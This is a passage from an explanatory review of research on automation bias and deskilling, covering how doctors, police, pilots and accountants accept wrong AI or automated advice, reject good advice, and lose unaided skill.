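When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The table has no unaided readings, so it does not show how many of these mammograms the readers would have rated correctly alone. Ten correct suggestions in a row had also given the readers some reason to trust the system. Sánchez adds that the study tested responses to supposed AI advice rather than a working product, and that the error rate of that advice limits what the study can predict about practice.

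### Physicians with wrong advice from language models

A language model gives fluent arguments for its suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

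Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

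Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. In the terms used here, this was advice on request, so the trial shows that wrong advice can do damage even when nobody is required to consult it. But no group worked without AI. The physicians with flawed advice received three wrong recommendations in place of three right ones, so the 14 points combine harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The published summary does not report results by level of experience.

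*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their unaided level. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents at two levels of training, who judged written breast-imaging cases. Residents at the higher level had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level, but the study included only 20 residents, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

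*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison by expertise. In it, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. AI assistance raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's wrong predictions made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resist bad advice.

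That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. To check the effect of expertise, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on cases that the AI also got right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But a student who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the difficult cases would also count as deferential, so this measure cannot separate resistance to wrong advice from diagnostic skill. Experience probably does protect against wrong advice, since the mammogram study also suggests that it does.

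Pathologists in a trial of AI support for diagnosing lung tissue were seldom misled. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists adopted the error to the patient's detriment in 12 of those (10%), far below the rates in the mammogram experiment. The errors in the lung trial were the AI's own, and some may have occurred on difficult slides that the pathologist would have misread anyway, which leaves less room for the AI to do harm. Planted errors can appear in cases that professionals would otherwise get right, so experiments that use them are better at showing that the bias exists than at predicting how often it will hurt a patient.

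### Why people accept wrong advice

Anchoring is the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgments toward it. Xu and colleagues tested it by varying when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some diagnosed each image alone and then saw the suggestion. Others saw the suggestion with the image, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden. Among physicians who also received a language model's explanation, seeing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. The suggestion evidently still influenced some participants after it was hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders because the AI was usually right, so answers anchored to it were usually right too.

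People may also know the right answer but not want to contradict the system. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies with 1,445 online workers, modeled on classic experiments in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. The workers classified simple images, a task people could do perfectly without help. A substantial share still followed wrong AI recommendations, partly because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI.

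These errors count as automation bias because the correct answer was obvious. The role of discomfort is less certain because the researchers measured it but did not vary it directly. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious consequences, which is encouraging for medicine and the courts, but online workers do not have to explain to a supervisor why they disagreed with an algorithm. Liel and Zalmanson trace the pressure to conform to the legitimacy that workplaces give to algorithms. Making a system compulsory might add to that legitimacy, but their studies did not test this.

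Explanations can persuade people without helping them judge whether the advice is right. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 evaluators who screened 48 entries in an innovation contest. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

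In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, which concludes that rationales suppress "productive overrides" by replacing independent checking. Evaluators who were given rationales rejected more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

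Xu and colleagues' experiment with 623 members of the public shows how an explanation can help on average but do harm when the AI is wrong. Each participant judged whether the moles in 12 images were melanomas, and the AI was right on ten of them.

| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
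| Prediction with language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The average depends on how often the AI is right. For the explained predictions it is

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 7.7

The explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An organization that looked only at average accuracy would then adopt explanations, even though they would make the AI's remaining errors harder to catch.

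Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians, by contrast, did best with a prediction without an explanation. They did 8.1 points better than with a language-model explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Citations, unlike a written rationale, give doctors a source to read, but doctors who see them can still abandon right answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and the passages it cited. Before deciding whether to change their answer, the physicians had to rate whether each passage supported the model's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but abandoning 23 right ones.

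Physicians' ratings of the citations predicted whether they would keep their own correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. Physicians often failed to notice when a passage concerned the right disease but did not establish the answer. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who was already inclined to accept the answer may have rated its sources more generously. Still, requiring these physicians to check the sources did not reliably prevent them from accepting wrong answers.

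Explanations do help in some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With a language model's explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of correct AI answers and recovered from 47.5% of wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the answer. Their accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%, though they still failed to recover from more than half of its errors. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. The explanation therefore made it easier to use the available evidence. A layperson cannot check an explanation of a mole photograph this way, and that explanation mostly added confidence.

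### VioGén and Spanish police

In 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén, a statistical system to help police protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. Officers must use it, completing a questionnaire after they take the woman's statement. The version that has drawn most of the criticism had 35 yes-or-no items on matters such as threats, weapons, earlier assaults, jealousy, the man's criminal record and the woman's circumstances. The software converts the answers into one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Each level comes with protective measures, from occasional contact to constant protection, and police repeat the assessment as a case develops.

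Officers may raise the risk level if they think the software has set it too low, but they may not lower it. The rule protects a woman from an officer who does not take her seriously. It also means that when the level is too high, officers have to provide the extra protection anyway.

The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, reported in its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. The ministry had not given Eticas access to the system's data, so the auditors relied on public records and interviews with lawyers and with women who had been through the process, most of whom reported problems with it. A woman often has to answer the questions soon after an assault, when she may be frightened or confused, and the software cannot correct for an answer she gets wrong.

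*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (New York Times, 2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk. Officers accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The newspaper counted at least 247 women killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

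The ministry defended the system to the newspaper, saying that the killings amounted to 0.03% of the 814,000 women assessed since 2007 and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. It also says officers should override the score when the evidence calls for it. The fall in repeat attacks coincided with other changes in law and policing, so it does not isolate the effect of the software. Most women in the system have negligible or low scores, and some killings would occur among them even with a good tool, so the 55 killings do not show that the scores are useless.

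Whether the 95% figure reflects automation bias depends on what officers could have seen. They meet the woman, hear her account and may know the man, so they often have information that the questionnaire leaves out. But even careful officers would often agree with a score that was usually right. A better measure would be how often officers raised the score for women whose partners later attacked them, compared with other women who had the same original score. This comparison would still mislead if the added protection prevented attacks, because successful overrides would look unnecessary.

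Officers also have reasons to accept a low score that are unrelated to trust in software. Raising it creates work for a busy station, and the officer has to justify the change. Accepting it may also shield him from blame, as in Albright's model of bail decisions. Making it easier to raise a score would address these incentives, while training officers to be skeptical of algorithms would not.

In January 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2, which removed the negligible level, so every woman with an active case now has at least a low rating. The change reduces the harm to women who would have been wrongly rated negligible, without relying on an officer to notice the error. Women whom the system wrongly rates as low still depend on someone to raise their rating.

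### Face-recognition matches

American detectives have accepted wrong face-recognition results without corroborating them, even where rules prohibited this. The software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Many police departments treat a match only as a lead, which officers must corroborate before making an arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he did not commit. A search by the state police had matched a blurry image of the thief with Williams's old driver's license photograph. The report on the search stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give grounds for an arrest. A detective then showed a photo lineup that included Williams to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, and she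 picked him out.

The same resemblance caused both identifications, so the lineup was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. Suppose a search covers a million photographs, and one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to count as a match. The database then contains about ten such people. A witness who compares one of them with five ordinary strangers will probably choose the lookalike. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone location, a fingerprint or an alibi. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one.

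There have been other cases like his. *Arrested by AI* (Washington Post, 2025) examined records from 23 police departments that had kept detailed accounts of their searches. Fifteen of them had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policy. It also identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. Basic steps such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos would probably have cleared them.

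These eight arrests meet the test for automation bias because evidence against the match was easily available. They do not show how common the mistake is, since nobody knows how many matches detectives correctly rejected. They also show the limits of restricting how a system's output may be used. The Detroit report carried a warning about what a match could not prove, but nobody stopped the case when the detective had no other evidence.

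### When people reject good advice

Most of the studies so far looked for harm from wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to both right and wrong advice, and found that people relied on AI too little overall. It combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included skin cancer, colonoscopy images, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time.

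People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

| Type of disagreement | Cases | Person ends up right | Person ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| AI wrong, person right at first | 13 | 10 | 3 |

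Rejecting good advice therefore caused about five times as many errors as accepting bad advice. Someone who followed the AI in every disagreement would have made 13 errors in these cases, fewer than the 17 that people made. By the odds test, the average participant should have deferred more often.

People also had trouble telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues measured this with signal detection theory, treating correct advice as the signal. The ability to discriminate is

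*d′* = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The pooled figures of 34% and 20% give −0.41 − (−0.84), or about 0.43. A person who could not tell right from wrong advice at all would score 0, and one who followed 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice would score about 2. Explanations brought no clear overall improvement in the four datasets that included them.

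This finding and the mammogram result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Someone who is poor at telling good advice from bad will accept too much bad advice if they trust the system and reject too much good advice if they distrust it. How the work is arranged affects which happens. In the datasets on faked videos and rearrests, people had recorded their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had a position to defend. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Many of Berger's participants were members of the public with no professional duty to consider the advice, so the 34% figure should not be applied directly to a hospital that requires its doctors to use a system.

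### Deciding first and other forced reflection

If anchoring causes over-reliance, requiring professionals to record their own judgment before they see the AI's might reduce it. Xu and colleagues recommend this, and their physicians were less deferential when they worked in that order, but their final accuracy did not improve. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In a face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from deciding first. The better argument for recording judgments first is that a hospital could then measure how much the AI's advice influences decisions.

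Deciding first is one example of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that make people think before they accept advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, point out that such designs reduce over-reliance at the price of more under-reliance. In a yes-or-no task with a system that is right a share *p* of the time, a forcing design improves accuracy only if

fall in acceptance of wrong advice × (1 − *p*) > rise in rejection of right advice × *p*

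If a system is right 90% of the time, rejecting its right advice one percentage point more often cancels the benefit of accepting its wrong advice nine points less often. At 99%, it cancels the benefit of a 99-point drop. As systems improve, forced reflection on every case therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. It can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more damage than rejecting a right one, as when a detective arrests an innocent person instead of investigating for another week.

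Lu and colleagues found this trade-off with a different remedy, a second opinion shown beside the AI's recommendation. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the second opinion always appeared, they accepted less wrong advice but rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Many second opinions disagreed with the AI when it was correct. Letting participants request a second opinion sometimes reduced over-reliance without making them reject more correct advice, but only among those who requested one, and only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

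Berger and colleagues propose removing the advice altogether. In their arrangement, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time, the AI 90%, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%, so accuracy is

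72% + (26% × 0.8) = 92.8%

One person who received the AI's advice and responded as people did in the ten datasets would reach 84.5%. In the actual data, the advantage was smaller, about 4.5 percentage points on average, because people and AI often make the same mistakes. Tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, much less often than people who received the advice directly, but the method did better overall because it adopted far more of the AI's correct answers.

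It also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a clinic short of radiologists may not have one available. It changes the professional's authority too. She decides without pressure from the system, but when she disagrees with it, a colleague makes the final decision.

A less demanding approach is to direct attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each recommendation, a colored traffic light and a rating generated by three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage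 points higher than those who didn't.

The score covered all six cases, so it accounts for any good advice that physicians rejected because of the warnings. But half the recommendations were wrong, so the warnings were far more useful than they would be with a system that is rarely wrong. The planted errors were also ones that other models could detect. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green, and the physician would have one more reason to accept the wrong advice.

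## Deskilling: losing the ability to decide without the system

A physician needs skill of her own to recognize and reject a wrong recommendation. If working with the system weakens that skill, she will accept more wrong advice over the years, and nobody will notice as long as the system is usually right. This loss of skill is called deskilling, and its sign is that physicians perform worse without the system than they did before it was introduced.

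A clinician's unaided results can get worse for reasons other than deskilling. She may still have the ability but not try as hard, because she is used to a system that catches what she misses. Her patients may have changed, so there is less to find. A department's average can also fall because its newer members never acquired the ability. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (Natali et al., 2025) calls this failure to learn "upskilling inhibition" and treats it separately from deskilling.

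The distinction matters because the remedy depends on the cause. A doctor who has lost a skill needs practice to rebuild it, whereas one who has been making less effort may try harder as soon as she knows that nothing is backing her up. If only the patients have changed, no remedy is needed.

| Explanation | What has changed | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The professional's ability | Worse results on the same test cases, even when she tries hard, and slow recovery |
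| Reduced effort | Her attention or motivation | Quick recovery when the stakes rise or the system has gone for good |
| Changed mix of cases | The patients | Stable results on fixed test cases, and a similar decline among colleagues who never had the system |
| Failure to learn | The training of newcomers | Worse unaided results among trainees randomly assigned to learn with the system |

A good test of deskilling would start with recorded examinations in which experts have already located every polyp. Doctors would first look for the polyps without AI. A randomly chosen half of the doctors would then work with AI for a year, and all of them would take a similar test at the end. The best-known study used ordinary patients and had no comparison group.

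### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using a polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The detector then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The endoscopists had no say in this, so their exposure was compulsory, at the level of advice shown by default. Because they all worked under the same arrangement, the study cannot show whether the lack of choice mattered.

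The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the three months before the detector arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In about three months afterwards, on days when the detector was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points. If every examination counts as an independent observation, its standard error is

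√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The range within about two standard errors of the estimate is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce such a drop.

But the examinations were not independent, because 19 doctors performed all of them. If doctors with high detection rates did a smaller share of the work in the second period, the overall rate would fall without anyone getting worse. Budzyń and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that gives each doctor a separate underlying rate. The odds of finding an adenoma still fell by 31%, with a range from 11% to 47%.

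A model of this kind usually assumes that AI affected every doctor equally. If some doctors changed much more than others, 19 doctors are a small sample, however many patients each of them examined. Suppose that the true change varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error then grows to

√(2.3² + 10² ÷ 19) = 3.2 points

and the range runs from a loss of about 12 points to no loss at all.

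The drop seemed to vary among endoscopists. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, who performed about three-quarters of the examinations. The men's result is consistent with no change, and the women accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. The women had started with unusually high rates, and an unusually high first reading is often partly luck, so the next one tends to be lower. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centers, since the two with the highest starting rates also fell the most.

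Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a decline "in several centers and among most endoscopists" pointed to a real change in behavior. Only four endoscopists improved. The published chart covers the 15 who did at least ten examinations in each period. If 11 of them declined, the chance of seeing at least that many declines would be about 6% if each doctor were equally likely to improve or decline. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University who was not involved, told the same outlet that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in so few examinations, but he still called the result "certainly a signal."

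### An aided rate below the old unaided rate

On days when the detector was on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). That was higher than their unaided rate on other days, but lower than the 28.4% they achieved before they had AI. A randomized trial elsewhere had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth, an increase that would have taken the Polish doctors to about 34%.

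Loss of unaided skill does not easily explain this, since the detector should have helped make up for it. Let *d* be the drop due to deskilling, *c* the drop due to anything else, such as different patients, and *b* the benefit of having the detector on. If lost skill makes no difference while the detector is on, then

without AI: 28.4 − *c* − *d* = 22.4

with AI: 28.4 − *c* + *b* = 25.3

The second line gives *c* = 3.1 + *b*. If the detector did no harm, at least half of the six-point drop came from something other than deskilling. If it added 2.9 points, none of the drop came from deskilling.

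But lost skill may well lower detection even while the detector is on. A detector can only mark what the camera shows, so an endoscopist who has become less thorough about looking behind the folds of the bowel will miss polyps with or without it. The whole drop could then come from the doctors' lost skill, with the detector making up 2.9 points of it. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% was also not statistically significant. The low aided rate is therefore a reason to suspect a second cause, but it cannot show how large that cause's effect was.

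Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures, which is that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit. The trials compare AI with unaided examinations, and the doctors who perform those may do worse than they used to if they have been working with AI on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking for each trial whether those doctors had used AI.

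### What the critics said

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the study. This freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that a busier schedule could have left doctors with less time or made them more tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

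Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Zhou considers this an important gap because shorter inspections find fewer adenomas. Hurried inspections would also have lowered detection on the days with AI, which fits the low detection rate on those days.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, so these differences do not explain it. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the unaided patients in the second period had been randomly assigned to an AI-free day.

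Other measures of detection did not clearly decline. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But this is weaker evidence against deskilling than it seems, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the data would fit even a decline of nearly half. They are also usually larger, and a doctor who was getting worse would probably miss small adenomas first.

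In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors had shifted their skill to other parts of their work. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps may practice spotting them less and concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be harmless as long as hospitals maintained the skills needed when AI fails. But the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else, so it gives no evidence of such a shift.

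In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the loss could be larger than the study suggested, because the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also turn into cancer and are harder to see. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the effect might be stronger for these lesions. They also described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish "whether this effect is genuine."

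### Follow-up studies in Norway, Japan and the United States

The closest follow-up comes from Norway and shares an author with the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

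For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did better afterwards than before AI, and three did worse. The data are consistent with a share afterwards of anywhere from about 23% to about 31%, so they do not rule out a modest loss. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but the measure ignores polyps under 5 millimeters, so it could miss a decline in finding the smallest ones.

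Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians performed their final examinations an average of about four months after those with AI, without retraining in between. If their detection did dip and recover, the cause was more likely reduced effort than lost ability, though ordinary work without AI is also practice.

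A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline, and those who started with high detection rates maintained them. However, the doctors could have improved for unrelated reasons over three years, which could hide some deskilling.

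A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), questions whether the adenoma detection rate still measures skill. Doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually conspicuous, so a frame on the screen seems unlikely to make doctors miss half of them. A difference between the patients in the two sets of rooms is at least as plausible an explanation, even though the researchers matched the groups.

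In the largest recent study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) randomly chose which US veterans' hospitals received detectors first, but they did not test doctors' unaided skill. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals with detectors and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without them. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of the 124 users surveyed worried about relying on the detectors too much, and the veterans' health system has since decided to buy them for all its hospitals. That will leave no hospitals without detectors for comparison, but the system could still test its doctors' unaided skill by switching the detectors off on randomly chosen days.

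Taken together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss among experienced endoscopists unlikely. A smaller or temporary one remains possible.

### Which flying skills fade

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer, and their evidence suggests that some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practiced.

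The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the moving map, some lost track of where they were or could not work out the next navigation step, and some failed to recognize that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. The study had no measurements from before the pilots started using automation, so it cannot prove that they once did better.

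*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that manual flying skills can fade too. In a simulator, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A pilot can stray further from the ideal path than he used to and still fly acceptably, and a precise measurement detects that decline while an overall grade may not. Long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings a month than short-haul pilots, and both groups use autopilots, so the gap between them is better evidence of the effect of lack of practice than of automation itself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite the study as a parallel to their own, but their endoscopists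 performed unaided colonoscopies throughout and so had much less opportunity to get out of practice.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at night, in turbulence, without knowing how fast they were going.

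They needed to do little more than hold the aircraft's pitch and power steady until the readings came back, which took about a minute. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot identified the stall, nor did the captain after he returned to the cockpit. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

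People often cite the accident as proof that automation deskills pilots. The copilot handled the plane poorly, but the crew's most serious failure was that they never worked out what was happening. Casner and colleagues found this kind of ability weaker. The design of the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept as valid, and started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose.

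France's accident investigators, the BEA, also found that neither copilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The accident is therefore at least as much an example of missing training as of deskilling. Operating rules also contributed to the lack of practice. Airliners cruise with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, so the rules expect crews to keep the automatic altitude control engaged except in special circumstances. Pilots can practice flying by hand while climbing or descending, but seldom at the altitude where this crew had to do it.

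### Does manual flying practice work?

In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert that urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Later that year it adopted a binding rule that, since 2019, has required pilots to use simulators to practice full stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes, and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed. Guidance from 2022 also asks airlines to adopt policies that let crews fly by hand on ordinary flights. European regulators have made similar recommendations.

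It is hard to know how much pilots practice manual flying. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. An airline can encourage manual flying in its handbook while its schedules and monitoring discourage it.

No study has shown that these measures prevent accidents like Air France 447, which are too rare to compare before and after a rule. Pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely, which is encouraging indirect evidence about hand control. The evidence is less encouraging about diagnosis, because a pilot who disconnects the autopilot on a clear day but keeps the moving map and the computer's steering cues is practicing hand control, the skill that Casner and colleagues found to be in better condition.

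Training can also prepare pilots for the test rather than for a real emergency. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies such as a stall, both as they had practised them in training and without warning. The pilots responded consistently to the familiar versions but more slowly and less consistently to the unexpected ones. This suggests that instructors should vary when and how failures occur. For the same reason, a hospital that holds a scheduled AI-free day each month may learn little about how its doctors would cope if the system failed without warning.

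### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff did not realize how much they had forgotten until the firm withdrew their software. For years, the program had automated much of the bookkeeping for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose value accountants write down over time. Accountants who were still responsible for that work found that they no longer understood it well enough to do it themselves.

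The researchers used interviews at the firm to reconstruct how this happened. The software worked well, so accountants stopped following what it did and checked its results less. As their understanding faded, they became less able to check the results and depended on the software more. Managers saw correct accounts throughout, so they had no reason to intervene.

This case is closer to required use than most experiments are, because the software was part of how the firm did its work. But it is a single case, studied because something had gone wrong, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. The account is persuasive about how a loss of skill can stay hidden, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

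### Ten minutes of help

Randomized experiments in 2026 found that people performed worse on their own after only a few minutes with AI, too short a time for an established skill to decay. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two and answered reading questions in the third. Half had a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could solve or skip.

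| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

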